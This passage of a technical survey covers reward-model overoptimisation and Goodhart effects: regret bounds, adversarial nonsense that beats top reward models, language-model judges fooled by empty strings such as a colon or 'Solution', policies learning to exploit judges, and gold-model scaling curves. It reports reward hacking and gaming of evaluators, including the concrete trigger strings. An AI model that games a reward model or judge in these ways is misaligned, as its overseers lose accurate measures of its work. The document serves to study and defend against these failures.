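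Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the study also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's ordinary output, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this sequence in 1% of its answers would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model. The gains in the theorem require far less divergence.

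The results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual problem with reward models, but the evidence is limited. The tests covered only two models and measured the distribution of scores, not errors. A search can also examine only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the declines Gao and colleagues observed need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that the errors are not independent of quality.

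### Errors that depend on quality

Even unbiased, normally distributed errors can cause a decline if bad outputs have noisier scores than good ones. Suppose again that half of all answers are right, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. The metric's error has a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, perhaps because wrong answers vary more.

An answer that scores 1 has a 69% chance of being right, but the chance falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 1.5% at a score of 5. To score 5, a right answer needs an error four standard deviations above average, while a wrong answer needs an error only 2.5 standard deviations above average. About one answer in 320 scores above 5, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is almost always wrong, even though a random answer is right half the time.

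Gui and colleagues prove the general result for normally distributed errors. As n grows, the quality of the best-of-n choice approaches the level at which the errors have the widest spread, if there is a single such level. If that level is below average, a large enough n gives a worse result than choosing at random.

In a related example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the metric is exact except when quality is between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with a large spread. Almost all extremely high scores then come from outputs in this middle range. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, the top of the noisy range, because outputs there need slightly less error to reach the threshold. Their main point still holds, because average quality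 would have risen without limit if the errors had been normal and independent of quality.

This failure seems uncommon in practice, at least with modest amounts of selection. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with answers that could be checked automatically, using 32 answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing code. In one of the worst cases, choosing the program that InternLM2-7B scored highest out of 32 reduced the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points compared with choosing one at random.

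### Errors that change no ranking

One objection is that a reward model's error may not affect which answer is chosen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. If a reward model adds 5 points to every answer, its average error is 5 points, but the best answer still scores highest. The constant makes no difference to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty either, because it raises every policy's reward equally.

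Even more kinds of error have no effect on best-of-n, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score doesn't change which response it selects. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is more sensitive, since doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty.

The objection is correct, so the premise that a learned metric has errors is too weak by itself. Harm depends on which outputs the metric overrates relative to others. Wahi illustrates this with a model that can produce only five outputs:

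| Output | Share of draws | True quality | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A single draw has an average quality of 0.31. Best-of-8 raises this to 0.68, mostly by finding output c. But larger samples are more likely to contain the overrated outputs d and e, so quality falls to 0.35 at n = 64 and to 0.10 at n = 1,000. The metric's average error over ordinary draws is only about 0.05. A metric that scored every output 0.5 above its true quality would have an error ten times as large but do no harm, because it would still rank the outputs correctly.

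Wahi's second metric instead gives the highest score, 0.90, to the worthless output a. The model already produces this output most often, so the optimiser does not have to search for rare outputs, and quality falls from the start, to 0.18 at n = 2 and almost to zero at n = 8.

For the same reason, KL divergence alone does not show how much harm an optimiser can do. In another of Wahi's examples, a model chooses equally among three worthless outputs, and the metric scores one of them 1 and the others 0, so it overrates the model's average quality by 0.33. A policy that chooses one of the correctly scored outputs 70% of the time has moved 0.28 nats from the original model, but the metric overrates it by only 0.15. A policy that chooses the overrated output 40% of the time has moved only 0.013 nats, but the metric overrates it by 0.40.

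## Why a low average error is not enough

In Wahi's five-output example, best-of-n ended up choosing a rare bad output that the metric overrated. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can fail in the same way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of a language model with three possible answers to a question. Quality here is acceptability, the probability that an answer is good enough to show to users.

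| Answer | Share of the starting policy's answers | True acceptability | Reward model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is a weighted average of true acceptability (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%) that labellers happened to like, such as a confident tone. Answer C has far more of that feature than A or B.

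An engineer would probably trust this reward model. On the starting policy's answers, its scores correlate at 0.88 with true acceptability. If labellers compared pairs of different answers from that policy and always chose the better one, the model would match 92% of their choices, well above the 60–75% that Lambert and Calandra report for real reward models. It ranks a pair wrongly only when the pair includes C, and a test on 50 answers has a 36% chance of including no C.

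Now suppose that the engineer optimises the policy with a KL penalty of weight β. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r − β × log(new probability / starting probability) must be the same for every answer. Therefore

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β).

Lowering β makes the optimisation stronger:

| β | Share of answer C | Average score | Average acceptability |
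| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first the policy mostly replaces B with A, and acceptability improves. Then it replaces A with C, whose score is only 0.02 higher. Once β is below about 0.008, the policy is worse than it was at the start, although its average score has risen at every step. Gans also proves that if the score equalled true acceptability, no value of β would make the policy worse than the starting one.

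### What a low average error guarantees

The reward model in this example was most wrong about the answer that appeared least often in its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies how much damage such mistakes can do when the average error is low. The paper measures error against the true reward, so its setting has no specification error.

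They measure the damage as regret, which runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst:

regret = (U_best − U_policy) / (U_best − U_worst).

U_policy is the average true quality of the policy's outputs, and U_best and U_worst are the highest and lowest averages that any policy can reach. In Gans's example, a policy that always gives answer B has a regret of 0.6, and one that always gives C has a regret of 1.

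Let D be the distribution of outputs used to train and test the reward model. The model's average error is the average over D of |R − U|, divided by the range of U. Fluri and colleagues call D safe, for an error limit ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. They assume the policy is the best possible one for that reward model.

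Their first theorem is encouraging. If D gives every output some probability, then for any regret limit there is an error limit low enough to make D safe. For a single question, it is enough that

ε < L × D_min / √2,

where D_min is the probability of the rarest output. For tasks with many steps, the limit also depends on how heavily later rewards count and on how much the policy's choices can change the total.

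A reward model can score a bad output highest only if it overrates that output, underrates the best one, or both, and these errors must add up to at least L times the range of U. The average weights each error by the output's probability in D. An error of this size therefore raises the average least when it falls on the rarest output, where it adds about L × D_min.

In Gans's example, a reward model could score A and B exactly and give C a score of 0.91 instead of 0.40. Its average error would be only 2% of the range of U, yet a policy optimised fully against it would always give C, the worst answer. This could not happen if the average error were below 1.4%.

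How low the average error must be depends on the probability of the rarest output, D_min. With a million possible answers, D_min is at most one in a million, so keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000007% of the range. There are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and no test set could confirm an error low enough for those. The formula is not much too strict, since Fluri and colleagues show that the true limit is at most √2 times higher.

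### Coverage

In practice, engineers can't choose ε to suit the rarest output. They train until the test error stops falling and have to accept the error that remains. For any fixed ε, Fluri and colleagues prove that D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and a coverage below ε, where coverage is the total probability of the policy's outputs in D. A reward model can then give the bad policy's outputs the top score, be exactly right about everything else, and still pass the test.

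Collecting different data does not always help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no outputs in common, every data distribution D is unsafe, because its coverage of these policies can't add up to more than 1, so its coverage of at least one of them must be ε or less. In a summary of the paper on LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the harmful answer in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. With an error limit of 1%, a hundred such styles are enough to make every D unsafe, since covering some styles well leaves less data for the others.

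There is also an exact test for whether a data distribution is safe when the optimiser has no penalty. It takes the form of a list of linear inequalities,

M · D > ε × (range of U) in every row.

But the matrix M depends on the true reward of every output. Anyone who could compute it would not need a reward model.

### The same theorems with a KL penalty

Fluri and colleagues show that a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the kind of outputs that labellers compared, only partly solves the coverage problem. If D covers every output and the starting policy leaves room for improvement, a low enough error guarantees that the optimised policy has less regret than the starting one. But comparisons drawn from the starting policy are unsafe for RLHF if, for every request, there is a bad answer that the policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

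The formula for the optimised policy shows why. Suppose a bad answer has a starting probability of one in a billion, all other answers have equal scores, and β is 0.05. The bad answer makes up half of the new policy's output when e^(lead/β) equals one billion, where the lead is how far its score exceeds the others. This requires a lead of 0.05 × ln(10^9), or about 1.04. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward model with this lead predicts that people would choose the bad answer over another answer 74% of the time. That is a fairly ordinary mistake, but a test on pairs from the starting policy would include the bad answer only about twice in a billion pairs.

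Making the bad answer a thousand times rarer cuts its effect on the test error a thousandfold but raises the necessary lead by only 0.35. The new policy would be about 9.7 nats from the starting policy, which is not unusual, since OpenAI's summarisation policies moved roughly that far before their quality began to fall.

These theorems are about the worst case. They prove that a harmful reward model with a low error exists, but not that training would produce it. Lukas Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that nobody has established how many of the failures seen in practice come from this mechanism. The proofs allow a reward model to be wrong about one output without being wrong about any similar one, but a real network that has learned to give a harmful answer a low score will probably also give a low score to the same answer with some words changed.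 Researchers have searched real metrics for errors to find out how far this protection extends.

### Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs

Distribution shift means that a metric's inputs differ from its training data. The resulting errors may raise or lower the score, so even a very different input won't necessarily score high. An adversarial input is one that a person or an optimiser has chosen because it produces an error.

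Image classifiers provided the first examples. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) traces the discovery to a 2014 paper, which showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published images that people saw as static or abstract patterns but a classifier labelled as familiar objects with near certainty. Howe and colleagues write that more than a decade of research has not produced a reliable defence against such inputs.

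*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar search on two recent reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The one built on Llama ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. A language model answered each request, and a fixed rule then swapped the answer's tokens for others, turning it into nonsense. The reward model scored the nonsense, and reinforcement learning used only these scores to train the language model to get higher ones.

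One version of the rule decoded the token numbers with another model's vocabulary, and the other shuffled the vocabulary at random. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored both GPT-5's answers and sequences of random tokens.

| Text | Llama-based model: average score | Share beating GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Share beating GPT-5's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
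| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimised nonsense, other vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised nonsense, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The random tokens are as unfamiliar as the optimised nonsense, but both reward models correctly gave them low scores. Shuffled text also scored badly with the Llama-based model before training, averaging −18.15. Shift alone therefore did not cause overestimates here. The high scores appeared only after an optimiser searched for them. One winning response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog was a jumble of programming terms and fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

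The errors were also confined to a narrow range of inputs. When Zhang and colleagues cut the nonsense from the first version of the attack to 1,792 tokens or fewer, its average score against the Llama-based model stayed below GPT-5's. At the full 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about 7 to more than 30. An engineer who checked the reward model only on shorter pieces of the same nonsense would have found nothing alarming.

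Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models have a fundamental weakness as optimisation targets. Their experiment shows that a top-ranked reward model has enormous errors and that ordinary reinforcement learning can find them, but not that ordinary RLHF would. The attack had no KL penalty, and its token-swapping rule let a fluent model produce nonsense from the first step. Without that rule, a chatbot would almost never write such text, so it would have very little chance to learn from the reward model's scores for it.

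*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports errors that a chatbot could reach more easily. It describes a language model trained to write natural-language responses that one reward model scored highly and others did not. The attack succeeded against three leading reward models, each with a different weakness. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model could give high scores to responses that only repeated the request. Llama-Nemotron 70B could reward gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4 340B gave unexpectedly high scores to responses without punctuation. A policy could repeat the request or omit punctuation by chance, without an attack designed to find these errors.

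### Judges that accept empty answers

Language-model judges fail in even simpler ways. In reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, the judge reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replies yes or no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was marking them correct.

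They then tested a range of judges on ten such strings, including a blank space, a colon and the word "solution" in several languages. The false-positive rate is the share of questions on which a judge accepted the string as a correct answer. The table compares this rate with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of human-checked judgements about ordinary responses.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate (one string, one dataset) |
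| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers more than four times as often. VerifyBench consists of real attempts to answer a question, so a judge can do well on it without ever having to reject an answer that is only a colon. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space as the answer to 57.7% of competition mathematics problems, its highest rate of accepting an empty answer.

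Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, was right on only 67% of VerifyBench, far less often than the better judges. But it extracts an answer and compares it with the reference, so it would not mark a lone colon as correct, because there is no answer to extract.

Asking judges to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five replies did not reliably reduce false positives. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's instructions worked better. On the competition mathematics problems, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 78.7% to 2.8%, possibly because the judge had been solving the problem itself and checking the reference answer instead of the response. On a dataset of open-ended reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

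An automatic search finds more effective strings than those ten, which people chose by hand. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) builds strings of one to seven tokens from continuations to which the judge assigns a high probability. It tested six open judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, the strings it found produced false-positive rates above 90% when they replaced the answer, compared with 54–72% for the hand-picked ones. They were less effective when combined with an incorrect solution, with rates reaching 58% on one specialised judge and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges.

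Some newer judges resist the known strings. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open judges on 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind. xVerify, a specialised judge with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems. The failure is not inevitable, although resisting a known list of strings is easier than resisting a search for new ones. The proprietary judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may have quite different rates.

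### Which errors a policy finds

A judge's error affects training only if the policy produces the string that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues tested this directly by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward. Before training, they calculated each pattern's exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × false-positive rate.

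If 2% of the 256 responses in each step contain a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, about three responses per step receive undeserved rewards.

The original policy rarely produced these patterns. They appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. In control runs of 300 steps, the policy never exploited the judge. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to the policy's earlier training data in varying amounts, up to 4% of the examples for each pattern. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from these altered policies.

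In all 12 runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six runs, and the one the policy produced most often came first in only two. In six further runs with just two patterns, which together made up less than 4% of the training data, the policy always exploited the one with higher exposure first.

However, exposure predicted only which pattern the policy exploited first. In several runs, a second pattern with a higher false-positive rate later overtook it. Optimisation began with the errors closest to the policy's existing behaviour and then moved to errors that earned more reward.

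Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts one of the eight, that response gets a weight of 2.47 in the update, but if the judge accepts six, each gets 0.54. An undeserved reward therefore has the most influence on problems the policy rarely solves.

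These results limit the premise that optimisation finds the metric's errors, because a policy will miss many of them in a run of ordinary length. But the control runs were short and used one small model, and the policy in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run learned to give empty answers without anyone planting them.

### Accuracy and robustness as models improve

Training selects a network by its errors on the training data, but many networks that do about equally well on that data behave very differently on other inputs. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the research organisation FAR.AI found that the random seed, or which of two nearby checkpoints from the same training run was used, could affect a classifier's resistance to attack more than doubling its size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold difference in size. Ordinary training doesn't favour the more resistant network, because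 the training data doesn't include the attacks.

More search can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If a metric badly overrates 1% of outputs, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If a better metric badly overrates only 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 has about the same chance. An optimiser that learns from the scores, as in the nonsense experiment, needs far fewer attempts than random sampling to find an overrated output.

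Extra training can improve a judge's accuracy while making it easier to exploit. One of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested was a fine-tuned version of another. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted a lone opening brace from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. When judges in the four-judge core experiment were compared in pairs, the less accurate judge was the more exploitable one less than half the time. Higher accuracy did not protect these judges, but four are too few to establish a general rule.

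Larger judges are not always better at rejecting empty answers. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty answers, but its judgements barely agreed with people's. The share of empty answers accepted rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Howe and colleagues ran a more systematic study of text classifiers with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. Their main attack appended ten tokens to a text and adjusted them until the classifier changed its answer. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, accuracy on ordinary inputs rose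 from 88% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, but resistance to the attack didn't improve.

One task resembled reward modelling because it used people's judgements of which of two responses was more helpful. Larger Qwen2.5 models were slightly more accurate on it (71% compared with 67%) but were not obviously more robust.

Model size helps more when the training data includes attacks. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become resistant, although each example took more computing power. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reports that larger models trained on random suffixes also became more resistant to optimised ones, while smaller models gained little. The attacker still had the advantage at every size tested, because when the defender doubled the computing power used for this training, the attacker could keep the same success rate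 by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually need less computing power than attack if the trend continues.

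## How much quality is lost when language models are optimised against reward models

An attacker can find answers that a reward model badly overrates, but most engineers optimise in the ordinary way. They need to know how much quality they can gain, when the gains stop and how much they lose by continuing. Finding out requires measuring true quality at many stages of optimisation. People can judge quality, but neighbouring stages differ so little that each measurement takes many comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided the need for human comparisons by using a gold reward model instead, and several later studies have copied their method.

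### The gold-model experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters answered a variety of written instructions. Gao and colleagues paired answers to the same instruction and labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

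They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n with n up to 60,000 and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score throughout. To make scores comparable, they set the starting policy's average score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that best-of-n selected using a 12-million-parameter proxy.

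| Answers drawn | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

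The proxy score never falls as the sample grows, but the gold score goes up and down. Averaged over many questions, the gold score changes much more smoothly, rising to a peak and then falling while the proxy score keeps rising.

### The shape of the curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score well:

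best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The αd term is the gain that optimisation would bring if nothing went wrong, and the β term is the loss that eventually outweighs it.

The square root appears because a small change to a policy alters its average score in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. For example, biasing a fair coin to land heads 51% of the time gives a divergence of 0.0002 nats, and 52% gives 0.0008. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to explain why reward-model scores rose roughly in proportion to d in its training runs.

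Best-of-n follows the same pattern. In the earlier example of answers with normally distributed quality and errors, the winner's score was between 1.84 and 1.90 times d at n = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The winner's true quality was always half its score, so it also rose almost in proportion to d. Independent normal errors therefore lower α but leave β near zero. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to the regressional Goodhart effect, and β mostly to the extremal effect, in which the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers.

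To find the peak for best-of-n, set the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, to zero. This gives

d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β).

In one caption, Gao and colleagues describe α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × e^(α/β − 1).

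Both constants cancel when distance and gain are measured relative to their values at the peak. At x times the peak distance, the gain as a share of its maximum is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
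| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

If these formulas are right, engineers who stop at half or twice the best KL divergence lose less than a fifth of the maximum gain. It is also hard to over-optimise by a large factor with best-of-n. If quality peaks at n = 100, doubling the divergence takes about 3,750 answers per question, and quadrupling it takes about 5 million.

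Reinforcement learning can overshoot with much less extra compute. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. At that rate, training for twice as long as the ideal would lose 39% of the gain, and training for 2.7 times as long would lose all of it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right when d is very small, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues kept it because a version without this problem was much worse at predicting the later stages of training.

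The infinite slope matters when Gao and colleagues use the formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on new labels. They assume that each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance and starts again at the steep beginning of the same curve. Under this assumption, retraining raises the final gold score by βd log k. This estimate grows without limit as k increases, so they expect it to fail above some k.

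### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same and β fell as the reward model grew. Even a slightly more robust reward model, with a lower β, can allow much more optimisation and a better result. In an illustrative case where α is 0.5, reducing β from 0.20 to 0.15 raises the peak gold score from 0.90 to 1.55 and moves the peak from 20 nats to 106.

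More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A reward model that always predicts 50% has a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. The number of different comparisons mattered more than the amount of training. Averaged over model sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same amount of training as four passes through 2,000, reduced it to 0.655.

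Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. Held-out loss is therefore a rough guide to how far engineers can optimise against a reward model, even in an experiment without specification error.

Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with. This comparison covers only two sizes, and both policies were far weaker than current ones. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for systems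 capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when optimisation is measured by proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score later reaches a higher peak.

### How much a larger set of comparisons can help

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, based on a simple mathematical model. Each possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses are suitable answers to any given prompt. Labellers compare M pairs of responses, and the optimised policy may move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows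 nothing about the rewards. The average gain is then at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The divergence K limits the gain because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses. The number of comparisons also limits the gain because M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data provides no information about other responses, so the policy can't do better than choose the best of those 2pM. The average maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N), which gives the second limit.

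Suppose p = 1, so that every response in the data is a possible answer to every prompt, and K is large enough not to matter. With 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 4.45 standard deviations. With 100,000 it is 4.94, only 11% higher. Doubling the 4.45 ceiling would take about 80 quadrillion comparisons. If only one response in a thousand suits each prompt, the same tenfold increase in data raises the ceiling by 32%, but it starts at only 2.47 standard deviations.

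Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons can bring the gain to within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when both M and K are large. Their proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimising harder against this proxy can't reduce the expected true reward. The theory explains why gains level off when data runs out, but the declines in Gao and colleagues' experiment come from trained reward models that fall short of the ideal.

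To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 user prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each reward model, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

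This peak rose almost linearly with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, a line based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between ten amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for a line based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. The result held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, and when they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Across all ten combinations of model, noise and method, the √(log M) line explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

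The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A line based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest reward model and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. √(log M) fitted significantly better for larger reward models trained on exact labels. Aouad and colleagues also chose the best n using gold scores, which engineers would not have in practice. If the formula holds more generally, it could help engineers choose a KL budget from the amount of data they have.

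### The gold model is also a learned model

A gold model makes these measurements affordable, but it can miss some of the loss in quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out specification error. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. If a gold model had replaced the people and made the same mistake, it would have scored the failed grasp as a success.

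The gold score also fails to reveal errors that the gold and proxy models share. Gao and colleagues built both kinds of model on GPT-3's architecture, and note that correlations between reward models may make their results differ from those based on people's judgments. If both models overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers will earn a higher gold score. A gold score can also be unreliable for a single answer. For the riddle, the gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge, the traditional answer, only 0.48.

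These problems suggest that gold-model experiments underestimate the loss of quality, but the experiments could also overestimate it. After heavy optimisation, the policy's answers may be unlike the gold model's training data too, and the gold model may score good ones too low. Showing that true quality rises and then falls therefore requires evidence from answer keys and from people.

### Evidence from answer keys

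Mathematics provides a simple test because researchers can compare a final answer with the correct one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier, a learned metric that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school-level problems and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, which gave the verifier around 750,000 labelled examples.

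On new problems, the model wrote many solutions and the verifier chose one. This improved results about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. But when Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of solutions for a model with 6 billion parameters, the share of problems solved rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suggest that searching more solutions eventually turns up wrong ones that the verifier rates highly.

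The reversal came from the verifier's learning error. It can't be due to a gold model's mistakes, because solutions were graded against the answer key, or to a difference between the training labels and the test, because both depended on the final answer. At n = 400, best-of-n has moved about 5 nats from the original model, well within the range in which Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall.

Gui and colleagues used four newer reward models to choose among up to 256 answers to school-level and competition mathematics problems. None of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically clear decline in quality. However, Cobbe and colleagues saw quality peak at 400 solutions, so this test can't show whether quality would also decline past that point with the newer models.

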